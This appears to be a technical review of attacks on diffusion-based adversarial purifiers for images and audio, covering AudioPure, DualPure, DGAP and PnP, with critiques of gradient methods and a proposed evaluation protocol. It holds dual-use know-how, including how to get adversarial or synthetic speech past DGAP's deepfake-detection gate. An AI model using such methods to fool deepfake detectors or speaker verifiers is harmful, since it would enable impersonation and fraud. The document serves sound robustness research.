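Their attack adjusts the image directly and then passes it through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using separate weights for each pixel. The attack learns these weights together with the direct changes to make the classifier fail. It must keep the LPIPS distance to the original image below 0.05, which replaces the usual limit on each pixel. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look.

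On CIFAR-10, the attacker averaged gradients over 128 runs, and the defender classified each image by a vote over 128 runs. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 92.19% to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another. On ImageNet, where the vote used eight runs, accuracy fell to zero with all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier didn't help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%.

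These figures aren't comparable with the 39.45% in the earlier table, because individual pixels can now change by more than 8/255. But they show that a vote may offer little protection against an attacker who isn't held to that limit. Kassis and colleagues relied on an LPIPS threshold from earlier work to judge whether people would overlook the changes, and didn't run their own user study.

### When a lucky run counts as a successful attack

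Repeated testing can also make an attack look stronger than it is. DiffHammer and DiffBreak both test the image at every step of the attack and keep the worst result. With 100 steps and ten runs per step, an image may be tested 1,000 times. An image that fails in only one run out of 200 would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once, but an attacker who submitted it ten times would have only a 5% chance of success. The 17.19% in the ten-run column is therefore probably too pessimistic an estimate for an attacker who gets ten submissions.

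Kassis and colleagues also ran a test that avoids most of this problem, in which they purified only the finished image, 20 times. The classifier labeled 30.86% of images correctly in all 20 runs. That test used a smaller classifier and a shorter attack, so the counting method explains only part of the difference.

Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack and found that it did less damage than first reported. For DiffPure, just one new purification of each finished image gave 55.49% accuracy instead of the published 46.88%, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the two sets of results. They warn against recording a success the first time an image fails. In an example they plotted, the loss at that moment was much lower than later in the attack, which suggests that the first failure was due more to the random draw than to the perturbation.

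A single run can also understate robustness. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one run per image, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50 runs. The 50-run figures vary less, but they describe a system that combines 50 runs, whereas DiffPure normally purifies each image once. For single-run use, the average accuracy over separate runs is a better measure, and Wang and colleagues report it alongside their ten-run scores.

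## Attacks on audio diffusion purifiers

Researchers have tested audio diffusion purifiers far less than DiffPure. The most thorough published attack on one is still Wu and colleagues' 2023 test of their own purifier, AudioPure. Their attacker knows the whole pipeline but computes gradients with the adjoint method, which made DiffPure look much more robust on images than it was.

### AudioPure's results

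The task is to recognise spoken digits. AudioPure runs at depth 3 in front of a ResNeXt, an image classifier that receives each digit as a mel spectrogram. The budgets are 0.002 for L-infinity and 0.253 for L2. The table gives accuracy in percent after different numbers of PGD steps.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
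| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 78 | 71 | 73 | 68 | 65 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 83 | 84 |

After 100 attack steps, AudioPure is 13 points more accurate than adversarial training under the L-infinity budget and 19 points more accurate under the L2 budget, but it loses three points on clean recordings. The adversarially trained classifier was trained only on L-infinity attacks, which partly explains the wider gap under L2. Five simpler defences, which smooth, downsample or filter the recording, all ended at 1% accuracy or below.

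AudioPure also worked with other classifiers. After 70 attack steps under the L-infinity budget, the four classifiers that take spectrograms kept between 79% and 85% accuracy. M5, which takes the waveform, kept 70%.

Wu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't need the pipeline's gradients. FAKEBOB, a query-based attack, left AudioPure with 86% accuracy, compared with 92% for adversarial training and 21% for the undefended classifier. For the other attack, they trained a copy of the classifier on the defended system's outputs, attacked the copy and fed the resulting recordings to the real system. AudioPure kept 99% accuracy at depth 1 and 94% at depth 5. However, the recordings made for the depth-5 test were weak attacks, since even the undefended classifier kept 58% accuracy on them.

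### Depth and budget

A deeper purifier withstands larger perturbations but makes more mistakes on small ones. Wu and colleagues measured this with ten-step PGD at four L-infinity budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Budget | No purifier | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 7 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 74 | 66 |
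| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 57 | 63 |

The best depth rises from 1 at the smallest budget to 5 at the largest. In another experiment at depth 5, accuracy fell from 82% at a budget of 0.01 to 67% at 0.02, 42% at 0.03, 14% at 0.04 and zero at 0.05.

For depths up to 5, most of the variation in both experiments comes down to one ratio: the standard deviation of the purifier's noise divided by the budget. Using the noise levels of DiffWave's schedule, the 21 results fall into order:

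| Noise divided by budget | Number of results | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 10 | 82–94% |
| 1.9 to 2.5 | 4 | 67–76% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 53% |
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 4 | 14–42% |
| Below 0.8 | 2 | 0% |

An operator could use this as a rule of thumb for choosing the depth, at least against an attack of this strength. It doesn't show that the noise hides the perturbation, since even with noise three times the budget, the clean and attacked recordings are about 42 standard deviations apart after noising. Increasing the depth also makes the network remove more noise, which may be why it helps.

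At depth 10, accuracy stays between 63% and 68% while the budget grows eightfold. It is a percentage point higher at 0.008 than at 0.002, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Most of the errors at this depth probably come from damage to the speech. Ten steps of PGD may also be too few to make use of a larger budget.

The drop to zero accuracy at a budget of 0.05 is some evidence that the attack works, because a completely useless gradient might leave accuracy high at any budget. But a perturbation that changes every sample by 0.05 is only 6 dB quieter than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1. Random noise that loud might also ruin recognition, and Wu and colleagues don't report a comparison with it.

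### Waveforms, spectrograms and keywords

DiffSpec, the version of AudioPure that purifies spectrograms, starts out slightly more accurate than the waveform version but falls behind as the attack gets longer. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Purifier | Clean | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (DiffWave) | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
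| Spectrogram (DiffSpec) | 99 | 92 | 71 | 74 | 49 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the 35-point gap under L2 to the information that a spectrogram discards. DiffSpec works on images of 32 by 32 values, while a second of waveform has 16,000 samples. But the purifiers also differ in architecture and training. Wu and colleagues trained DiffSpec themselves and downloaded a pretrained DiffWave.

Inaccurate gradients could also explain some of the gap. Between 10 and 100 attack steps, DiffSpec loses 21 points under L-infinity and 25 under L2, while the waveform purifier loses five under each. The waveform purifier's smaller loss could mean that it is robust or that the attacker's gradient is poor. The adjoint method's error may well differ between the two networks because they are so different, so the ranking could change with exact gradients.

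The other dataset contains recordings of four spoken keywords. For this test, Wu and colleagues set the depth to 2 and used a recurrent classifier. Accuracy was 91% on clean recordings and 61% after ten steps of PGD at the 0.002 budget.

The 61% on keywords is much lower than the 90% that AudioPure kept on digits at the same depth and under the same attack. Random guessing among four keywords would give about 25%. With 100 test recordings, the 61% could be off by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain the 29-point gap. Wu and colleagues don't report a longer attack on the keywords, but on digits, going from 10 to 100 attack steps lowered AudioPure's accuracy by another five points.

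### How strong was the attack?

Wu and colleagues describe their gradients as full and accurate, and say the adjoint method avoids running out of memory. Memory should hardly have been a problem at depth 3, because ordinary backpropagation would store the network's activations for only three passes over one second of audio. When they fine-tuned DiffWave on keywords, each GPU processed two recordings of up to 1.92 seconds at a time, which takes a similar amount of memory.

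It is hard to predict how much the adjoint method distorted the result. On a ten-step image purifier, replacing it with exact gradients halved robust accuracy. AudioPure takes fewer steps, so errors have less chance to build up, but each step is coarser and removes about half the noise or more.

Some results suggest that the attack could have been stronger. Any perturbation within the L-infinity budget also fits within the L2 budget for a one-second recording, so the best L2 attack must do at least as much damage. After 100 steps, the L2 attack lowered accuracy by six points more than the L-infinity attack for adversarial training and 22 points more for DiffSpec, but it lowered accuracy no further for AudioPure. Perhaps concentrating the perturbation on certain samples doesn't help against AudioPure, but the attack may also have missed those samples because its gradient was inaccurate.

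FAKEBOB's results are also suspicious. PGD differentiates through the pipeline, so it should do far better than FAKEBOB, which only uses the pipeline's outputs. Accuracy under PGD was 20 points lower than under FAKEBOB for the undefended classifier and 21 points lower for the adversarially trained one, but with AudioPure the difference was only two points.

Wu and colleagues defend the attack with two checks. First, they tried up to 150 PGD steps and found that accuracy levelled off after about 70, which they take to mean that the attack was nearly optimal. But accuracy also levelled off in the BPDA attack on the vocoder, and that attack missed almost all of the vocoder's weakness. Second, they averaged gradients over several runs, plotting EOT sizes up to about 25, and this barely changed the result. If the purifier's noise were the main obstacle to the attack, averaging should have helped,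 as it did with DiffPure. So either the noise matters little at depth 3, or the gradients share an error that averaging cannot remove.

The paper does not report how many digit recordings the attack tests used. A plausible guess is 100, because the accuracies are all whole percentages and the keyword and timing experiments used 100 recordings each. With 100 recordings, the 84% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Four different undefended classifiers also score 100% on the clean digits, which suggests that the test set was small or contained mostly easy recordings.

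The paper also does not report how many times each attacked recording passed through the purifier. If it was once, the 84% accuracy is for an attacker with a single attempt. If the attacker submits each recording ten times, the share the model gets right every time could range from 17% (0.84¹⁰), if every recording is equally likely to fail on each attempt, to 84%, if the same recordings always fail.

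### DualPure and a repeat of the AudioPure test

As of December 2026, no published test of AudioPure appears to have used gradients confirmed to be exact. Such a test is technically feasible, since Makarov and colleagues backpropagated through 25 steps of a diffusion speech enhancer in 2025, and Du and colleagues did so through 100 steps on images in May 2026. Bai and colleagues tried AudioPure on speaker verification in July 2026, mainly to compare its noising and denoising stages.

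The closest thing to a re-evaluation is *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, an undated student project published as a web page. It repeats the spoken-digit test, apparently with 100 recordings and five runs, and adds DualPure, a newer purifier.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *DualPure* for voice commands in self-driving cars, where AudioPure would be too slow. It first disrupts the waveform to weaken any perturbation, then runs a diffusion model on the frequency representation. They report gains of about 6.3% under white-box attacks and 1.08% under black-box attacks. The white-box figure is hard to interpret because their abstract doesn't say how the attacks computed gradients. If the attacker couldn't differentiate through the waveform stage, for example, some of the gain could come from a blocked gradient.

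The table compares the student project's results with the original ones for AudioPure, as accuracy in percent.

| Purifier and source | Clean | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, Wu and colleagues | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| AudioPure, student project | 95.2 | 80 | 63 | 59.6 | 29.2 |
| DualPure, student project | 95.3 | 84.4 | 74 | 55 | 41.2 |

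AudioPure does far worse here, especially under L2, where it scores 55 points lower than in the original test. The page omits the perturbation budgets, AudioPure's depth and how the attack computed gradients. A larger budget alone could therefore explain the lower scores. The undefended classifier's accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it is close to zero in both tests.

Still, the results look more like those of a working attack. The L2 attack does much more damage than the L-infinity attack, and PGD does more than FAKEBOB, which left AudioPure with about 78% accuracy. Accuracy was also still falling between 70 and 100 steps, from 65.2% to 63% under L-infinity and from 31.2% to 29.2% under L2. This makes the original 84% more doubtful, but one anonymous page with missing settings isn't enough to replace it.

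DualPure scored 11 points higher than AudioPure under L-infinity and 12 points higher under L2, and it took 0.07 seconds per recording instead of 0.50. This seems to conflict with the claim that diffusion works better on waveforms, since DualPure runs its diffusion model on frequencies, but its waveform stage may explain the difference. The student project's defence, MultiDiff, scored 83.2% and 43.8% in its stronger version. It appears to purify the recording from several random starting points and keep the output that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. Choosing one output can also obstruct gradients, so MultiDiff's lead needs the same kind of check.

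### DGAP: purifying only suspicious recordings

Attackers can also perturb synthetic speech so that a deepfake detector accepts it as genuine. Strong purification may erase the traces of synthesis along with the perturbation, so *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) introduces DGAP, which purifies strongly only when it suspects an attack. It handles each recording v in three stages:

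1. Purify v lightly and compute the gap d = s(v) − s(P(v)), where s is the detector's score for genuine speech and P is the light purifier.
2. Flag the recording if d is above a threshold η, set from the mean and spread of the gaps on recordings without attacks.
3. Purify flagged recordings strongly before the final decision, and pass all others to the detector unchanged.

The idea is that an attacked recording gets its high score from a fragile perturbation, so even light purification lowers that score sharply, while an ordinary recording's score should barely move. The DGAP experiments covered depths from 20 to 300 steps, with settings chosen separately for each detector. For the AASIST detector, strong purification uses 280 steps and takes 42 seconds, while light purification takes 6 seconds, which implies about 40 steps.

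They tested DGAP on two detectors, against an attacker unaware of the defence and an adaptive one. The adaptive attack used identity BPDA, with 20 PGD steps and 8 EOT samples per step. Both attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.005. The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better for the defender. "Uniform diffusion" applies the same purifier to every recording at one moderate strength.

| Defence | AASIST, unaware attacker | AASIST, adaptive attacker | RawGAT-ST, unaware attacker | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attacker |
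|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92% | 64.17% | 21.04% | 23.33% |
| Quantization | 4.08% | 16.67% | 9.16% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75% | 23.33% | 11.71% | 14.17% |
| Uniform diffusion | 9.17% | 26.67% | 9.25% | 14.17% |
| DGAP | 4.25% | 25.00% | 4.33% | 13.33% |

On AASIST, the adaptive attack raises DGAP's error rate from 4.25% to 25%. Quantization, which rounds the samples to a coarser scale, does better at 16.67%. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP has the lowest error rate, but its lead over uniform diffusion and the band-pass filter is equivalent to only one recording. Its lead over uniform diffusion on AASIST is equivalent to two. The adaptive test used 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings, so each recording accounts for 0.83 points.

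The comparison with quantization probably overstates DGAP's relative robustness. Identity BPDA suits rounding much better than it suits diffusion, so an attack with exact gradients could raise DGAP's error rate a good deal, while the error rate measured for quantization is likely closer to its true worst case.

Quantization is not a general solution either. With quantization, a third detector, Res-TSSDNet, had an error rate of 54.29% under a C&W attack that ignored the defence, compared with 21.40% with DGAP. Quantization also raised the detector's error rate on unattacked recordings from 2.17% to 8.33%. The DGAP evaluation did not include the adaptive attack on this detector, which was the hardest of the three to protect.

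### Getting past the gate

DGAP loses most of its advantage because its gate usually fails to flag the adaptive attacker's recordings. The gate flagged 93.0% of attacked recordings on AASIST and 94.4% on RawGAT-ST when the attacker was unaware of it. Against the adaptive attacker, it flagged 33.3% and 34.2%. The other two thirds went to the detector unpurified.

An attacker can get past DGAP by meeting two conditions. With τ as the score a recording needs to pass as genuine, they are

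s(v) ≥ τ and s(P(v)) ≥ s(v) − η

If the attacker raises s(v) only just to τ, the lightly purified copy needs a score of at least τ − η, which can be too low to fool the detector. Strong purification never runs, so its strength doesn't affect this attack. DGAP is then easier to defeat than a purifier that applies the light setting to every recording, because that purifier would require the copy itself to reach τ.

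The adaptive attack in the paper doesn't directly target these conditions. The gate affects which recording reaches the detector in each run, but under identity BPDA the gradient has no term that pushes the gap below the threshold. When a recording passes unflagged, the attacker gets the gradient of the detector alone. A better attack would raise the scores of both the original and the lightly purified copy. To get exact gradients, it would need to backpropagate through only about 40 denoising steps on AASIST, less than half as many as DiffPure uses on images.

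The published attack was so short because it takes a lot of computing time. With 20 steps and 8 samples, each recording goes through DGAP 160 times. At the speeds measured for AASIST, that takes about 16 minutes if the gate never flags the recording and just over two hours if it always does. The DGAP paper acknowledges that more steps or samples might weaken the defence further. It suggests choosing the light purifier's depth at random, so that the attacker can't prepare for a single setting. An attacker could then average gradients over the possible depths too.

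## Is it the noise or the denoiser? An ablation on speaker verification

A diffusion purifier adds noise and then removes it, so leaving out one stage should show which one protects the system. Bai and colleagues did this with AudioPure in July 2026, using the speaker verification network ECAPA-TDNN. They ran 4,000 trials from VoxCeleb, half with two recordings of the same person and half with recordings of different people. Their main attack was MI-FGSM, a form of PGD that adds each new gradient to the earlier ones. It took 50 steps with an L-infinity budget of 30, presumably in 16-bit units, which is about 0.0009 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack raised the undefended network's equal error rate (EER) from 1.25% to 69.35%.

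### Leaving out the denoiser

In the first test, the attacker ignored the purifier. The table gives EERs in percent.

| Depth | Clean, full AudioPure | Clean, noising only | Attacked, full AudioPure | Attacked, noising only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.15 | 4.70 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 5.70 | 7.00 | 5.95 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise. The denoiser lowers the EER on attacked speech by 0.2 points at depths 1 and 2 but raises it by about a point at depth 3. At depth 1, it makes purification and verification together 11 times slower.

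Even the 0.2-point gap between AudioPure's noising stage and full AudioPure may be chance. The study's plain-noise baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.01, is practically the same defence as the noising stage at depth 1, which adds the same noise and multiplies the recording by 0.99995. Yet the baseline scored 3.80% and the noising stage 4.05%, which is a larger gap.

Adding plain noise also detects attacks about as well as AudioPure. Bai and colleagues flagged a recording when purification changed its verification score by more than a threshold, which they set so that 1% of clean recordings were flagged. AudioPure caught 94.75% of attacked recordings, and adding noise caught 94.55%.

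The study did not test AudioPure's denoiser alone. The closest comparison is DAP, which, according to the paper, denoises the attacked recording without adding noise first. Its EER was 28.15%, far worse than with plain noise, but DAP is a different network with different training.

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports the opposite experiment on images, in which DiffPure became more robust without its noising stage. But DiffPure's reverse steps also add noise, so removing that stage removed only part of the randomness.

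### Why the denoiser changed so little

AudioPure's output was almost as noisy as its noised input. Bai and colleagues measured this with SI-SDR, which compares the strength of the original speech with that of everything else in the recording, regardless of overall volume. On attacked recordings, SI-SDR was 12.49 dB after AudioPure and 12.42 dB after adding noise alone, a difference equivalent to removing less than 2% of the noise power.

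A mismatch in training data probably explains much of this. The ablation used the official AudioPure checkpoint, presumably the DiffWave model that Kong and colleagues trained on single spoken digits. VoxCeleb, by contrast, consists of interviews.

The last reverse step may also contribute. In Wu and colleagues' formula, that step adds fresh noise of 0.01, so at depth 1 it could put back as much noise as the network had just removed. But if the denoiser worked, the EER on clean speech should stay close to 2.8% at every depth, even with this added noise. The EER was 6.40% at depth 3, so the network must have left much of the noise in place or damaged the voices. The ablation therefore tests a denoiser that barely worked on this kind of speech, and a better one might have helped more.

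### A purifier that learns its noise

Bai and colleagues took the result as a reason to drop the denoiser and improve the noise. Their Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor, or PnP, uses a network to choose part of the noise for each recording:

noise(x) = 0.7 · u(x) + 0.714 · z

Here u(x) is the network's output, scaled to a fixed size, and z is Gaussian noise. The squares of the two weights add up to 1. (The published formula scales u(x) to a total length of 1, which would make it negligible beside z. The measured SI-SDR implies a much stronger signal, so the code probably scales it differently.)

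"Positive-incentive" noise is noise that makes the downstream task less uncertain. In practice, the developers train the network on pairs of clean and attacked recordings, using a frozen copy of ECAPA-TDNN. If s is the verifier's similarity score, x the clean recording, x′ the attacked one and P the purifier, the main loss is

max(0, m − s(x, P(x))) + max(0, m − s(x, P(x′)))

The loss falls as the verifier scores both purified recordings as more similar to the original speaker, and it stops falling at a margin m of 0.9 or 1. A smaller term penalises loud noise. The network thus learns its own perturbation, which helps the verifier recognise the speaker. Like the fine-tuned denoisers described earlier, it needs gradients from the downstream model during training. Its attacked training recordings are generated against the undefended verifier, so training never includes an attack on PnP itself.

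There are two versions. PnP-Gaussian adds the noise at full strength, which makes it almost three times as strong as the speech. PnP-Diff scales the recording and the noise as a diffusion model would, using its own 50-step schedule, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.01 after one step and 0.035 after two.

The learned denoiser seems to help. Two-step PnP-Diff contains Gaussian noise of about 0.025, roughly as much as AudioPure adds at depth 3. Its EER on clean speech is 2.40%, compared with 5.70% for AudioPure's noising stage at that depth.

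The study also tested three neural audio codecs as purifiers. Under the same purifier-unaware attack, all three did worse than plain noise, with EERs of 8.65% for AcademiCodec, 9.85% for SpeechTokenizer and 18.85% for DAC. DAC did the least harm to clean speech (1.70%) and AcademiCodec the most (5.35%), so the codec that best preserved the speaker's voice also removed the least of the attack.

### The ranking after the attacker adapts

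For the adaptive test, Bai and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier and the verifier together, again with 50 steps of MI-FGSM. They then removed the purifier and ran the same recordings through the verifier alone. The table gives EERs in percent and the SI-SDR of the purified recordings from the purifier-unaware attack.

| Purifier | Clean | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker | Adaptive examples, purifier removed | SI-SDR |
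|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, depth 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 | 12.49 dB |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 | 12.42 dB |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 | −9.45 dB |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 | 13.09 dB |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 | 3.67 dB |
| PnP-Diff, then AudioPure's denoiser | 1.80 | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 | 13.15 dB |
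| PnP-Diff, then a retrained denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 | 21.14 dB |

Plain noise and AudioPure were tied against the unaware attacker, but against the adaptive attacker the EER is 41.60% with noise and 10.40% with AudioPure. The noise is the same as AudioPure's noising stage, so the 31-point drop comes from adding the denoiser. The conclusion that noise supplies most of the robustness therefore holds only for an attacker who ignores the purifier. Bai and colleagues report both results but don't discuss the reversal.

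Plain noise also failed in earlier work. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested adding noise to the input of a system that identifies which of ten people is speaking. With the noise, the system kept 81.2% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack that ignored the noise, compared with 0% without it. Adaptive attacks that used EOT to average over the noise defeated this defense. Adding noise to the input of another network, which was adversarially trained, helped slightly, raising accuracy under an adaptive 100-step attack from 53.83% to 59.22%.

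PnP-Gaussian does worst, probably because the attacker can steer its noise predictor. The predictor computes its output from the attacked recording, and that output is louder than the speech, so a tiny change to the recording could change much of what the verifier receives. Without the purifier, the same recordings have an EER of 1.20%, about the same as clean speech.

Two-step PnP-Diff has the lowest EER, but it beats AudioPure by only 1.05 points. With 2,000 trials of each kind, chance could explain that difference. The attack was also fairly short. On the undefended verifier, going from 50 to 200 steps raised the EER from 69.35% to 81.20%, but the study doesn't report a longer adaptive attack or any adaptive results for the codecs.

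### Protection or a spoiled gradient

The 31-point gap has at least two possible explanations, both inferred here from the published figures.

The denoiser may give real protection by removing part of the perturbation while leaving most of the noise. The nearly equal SI-SDR values don't rule this out. The perturbation is about 22 dB weaker than the noise, so removing it completely would improve SI-SDR by only 0.03 dB.

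Alternatively, the denoiser may look protective only because the attack had trouble computing gradients through it, since it changes the sound so little when the attacker is unaware of it. Bai and colleagues don't report how they computed gradients through AudioPure. If they reused the adjoint method of Wu and colleagues, the gradients were approximate.

They don't mention EOT either. Their attack still does some averaging, because MI-FGSM with their settings never discounts old gradients. By step 50, its direction combines 50 gradients, each from a different random draw if the purifier draws fresh noise every time. This may be enough for plain noise but not for noise followed by a network. On spoken digits, EOT made little difference to AudioPure, but the gradients in that test came from the adjoint method.

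The combinations with PnP-Diff don't fit either explanation neatly. Adding AudioPure's denoiser to one-step PnP-Diff changed the adaptive EER from 11.15% to 11.95%, so it neither protected the verifier nor hindered the attack. But that denoiser learned to remove Gaussian noise, and PnP's noise isn't entirely Gaussian. The retrained denoiser cleaned the recordings much better, yet the EER rose to 20.60%. Better denoising evidently doesn't guarantee better protection, and an extra network doesn't always hinder the attack.

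The plain-noise result is also puzzling, because the attacked recordings gave an EER of 41.60% with the noise but only 2.40% without it. Noise adds no network for the attacker to exploit, so a perturbation that works across many random draws should also do some damage to the bare verifier. One possible cause is that the test reused noise the attacker had already optimised against, in which case the perturbation could depend on that particular noise and do little without it. The study doesn't report whether the noise was newly drawn for the test. If it wasn't, 41.60% overstates how weak plain noise is against an attacker who can't predict it.

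### The experiment that would separate them

A simple transfer test could settle much of this. The evaluator would take the recordings optimised against plain noise and run them through AudioPure at depth 1, without computing any new gradients. An attacker who knows about AudioPure is free to use these recordings, since they stay within the same budget. The steps would be:

1. Run the recordings through plain noise again, with several fresh draws, to check that the EER stays near 41.60%.
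2. Run the same recordings through full AudioPure, also with several fresh draws.
3. Compare the result with the 10.40% from the direct attack on AudioPure.

An EER near 40% with AudioPure would mean that the denoiser provides almost no protection and that the direct attack missed effective perturbations. Any EER clearly above 10.40% would show that the direct attack was too weak.

A result near 4% would mean that the denoiser stops perturbations that get through plain noise. That would support the first explanation but wouldn't establish 10.40% as the worst case, because a perturbation designed for AudioPure could still be more effective. Testing this would require exact gradients through the denoiser, averaged over fresh noise at every step.

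## Which image findings apply to audio, and how to run the missing test

Most published attacks on audio diffusion purifiers have at least one of the faults that weakened the early tests of DiffPure. The table compares their settings, and a dash marks an unreported setting. The "purifications" column shows how many times the evaluators purified each finished recording to score it. The last row covers an attack on a speech enhancer, because it is the only attack here with exact gradients.

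| Test | Gradient through the purifier | Attack steps | EOT samples | Purifications | Test inputs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühne and colleagues, sentences | None | Up to 5,000 | None | Possibly ten | 900 | Attack ignores the purifier |
| WavePurifier, sentences | None | – | None | – | 100 per attack | Attack ignores the purifier |
| DAP, speaker verification | None | 10–100 | None | – | 1,000 trials | Attack ignores the purifier |
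| DGAP, deepfake detection | Identity | 20 | 8 | – | 240 | Poor gradient, short attack |
| Fan and colleagues, voice cloning | Identity, or adjoint for one stage | 150 for identity | Up to 15 | – | 125 in the main test | Poor or incomplete gradient |
| Wu and colleagues, digits | Adjoint | 10–150 | Up to about 25 | – | Probably 100 | Inexact gradient |
| Wu and colleagues, keywords | Adjoint | 10 | – | – | 100 | Inexact gradient, short attack |
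| Student repeat of the digit test | – | 10–100 | – | Possibly five | Apparently 100 | Missing settings |
| Bai and colleagues, speaker verification | Whole pipeline, method unreported | 50 | – | – | 4,000 trials | Unchecked gradient, no reported EOT |
| Makarov and colleagues, speech enhancement | Exact | 150 | – | – | 100 pairs | Too little averaging |

The "possibly ten" for Kühne and colleagues is a guess. At depth 1 they report a success rate of 0.03% on 300 long sentences, which would be less than one sentence. Either they averaged over about ten purifications of each sentence, or the figure is a misprint for 0.33%.

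An attack that ignores the purifier is a weak test of security. Identity BPDA is not much better on diffusion purifiers. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 86.08% under identity BPDA, about twice its accuracy under exact gradients. DGAP's adaptive attack also looks short. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* reports that PGD took 100 steps to fool the undefended RawGAT-ST detector on 73.2% of recordings, but the adaptive attack used only 20.

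Even an attack through the whole pipeline can contain errors. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in several of other researchers' programs for computing exact gradients through image purifiers. In one case, a common software library rounds the time values it passes to the diffusion network, so the network can receive a slightly different value when the program recomputes a step. With corrected code and only ten attack steps, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test by Liu and colleagues. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the code may explain only part of the gap.

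Rounding could matter more for AudioPure. Its published attack also uses a continuous-time solver, but its network takes only whole-number steps. If rounding turned step 3 into step 2, the network would remove the wrong amount of noise. A plain loop over the three steps avoids this risk.

### What is different about audio

Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to have the same weaknesses as image purifiers, because neither their argument nor their gradient code depends on the type of data. But audio changes how hard the test is to run and what counts as a failure.

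AudioPure takes only one to three steps, so the evaluator can use ordinary backpropagation. Spectrogram purifiers take many more, with 136 per window in WavePurifier and up to 300 in DGAP's strong purification. Their conversion from sound to spectrogram can also make an exact gradient less useful. DGAP purifies amplitudes in decibels, and the derivative of 20 · log₁₀(A) with respect to the amplitude A is 8.7/A, so nearly silent parts of the spectrogram can produce very large gradients. These gradients are accurate only for changes smaller than the sound already there, and a normal attack step may be far larger.

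Audio researchers have also run purifiers on speech unlike the training data, such as using a model trained on spoken digits to purify interviews. Du and colleagues tested a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 35.48% with a diffusion purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 7.65% with one trained on pictures of food. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 90.79% to 82.75%. A mismatched speech purifier could likewise be much weaker under attack than its results on clean speech suggest.

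For transcripts, the evaluator should run one attack that raises the word error rate against the true words and another that lowers it against the target phrase. Voting is also harder than with images, because 50 purifications of a long sentence may give 50 different transcripts. The operator would have to align them and vote word by word. Counting any wrong word as a failure would be too strict, because even without an attack, a recogniser that gets each word right 99% of the time, independently, transcribes a 20-word sentence perfectly only 82% of the time.

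How much purification harms clean speech depends on the downstream model. Bai and colleagues found that AudioPure at depth 1 more than doubled their verifier's equal error rate on clean speech. But Whisper's word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings was lower with AudioPure (3.20%) than without it (3.88%). A recogniser that tolerates noise this well might work with a deeper purifier, so the test should include greater depths.

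In speaker verification, an impostor can keep trying unless the operator limits attempts, so evaluators should report how many attempts a robustness score allows. The equal error rate is calculated by choosing the threshold after the attack, but a real system has to set its threshold beforehand. Evaluators should instead keep the threshold chosen on clean speech and report how many impostors the system accepts.

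Longer recordings give the attacker more samples to change. With an L-infinity budget of 0.002, the perturbation's maximum L2 norm grows from 0.253 for one second of audio to 0.8 for ten seconds. After AudioPure adds its depth-3 noise, the clean and attacked versions are about 33 standard deviations apart instead of 10. This probably matters most for verifiers and deepfake detectors, which combine evidence from the whole recording into one score. A recogniser relies more on nearby sound for each word, so an attacker who concentrates the whole perturbation on one word leaves the others unperturbed.

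### The test, in order

An evaluator could test AudioPure as follows:

1. Fix the purifier's noise and compare the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss.
2. Attack the purifier with the same fixed noise.
3. Draw fresh noise on every run and increase the number of EOT samples until the result stops changing.
4. Increase the attack steps and the budget until accuracy reaches zero.
5. Try recordings that defeat simpler defences.
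6. Purify each finished recording many times and score the results by average, by vote and by any failure.

### Checking the gradient

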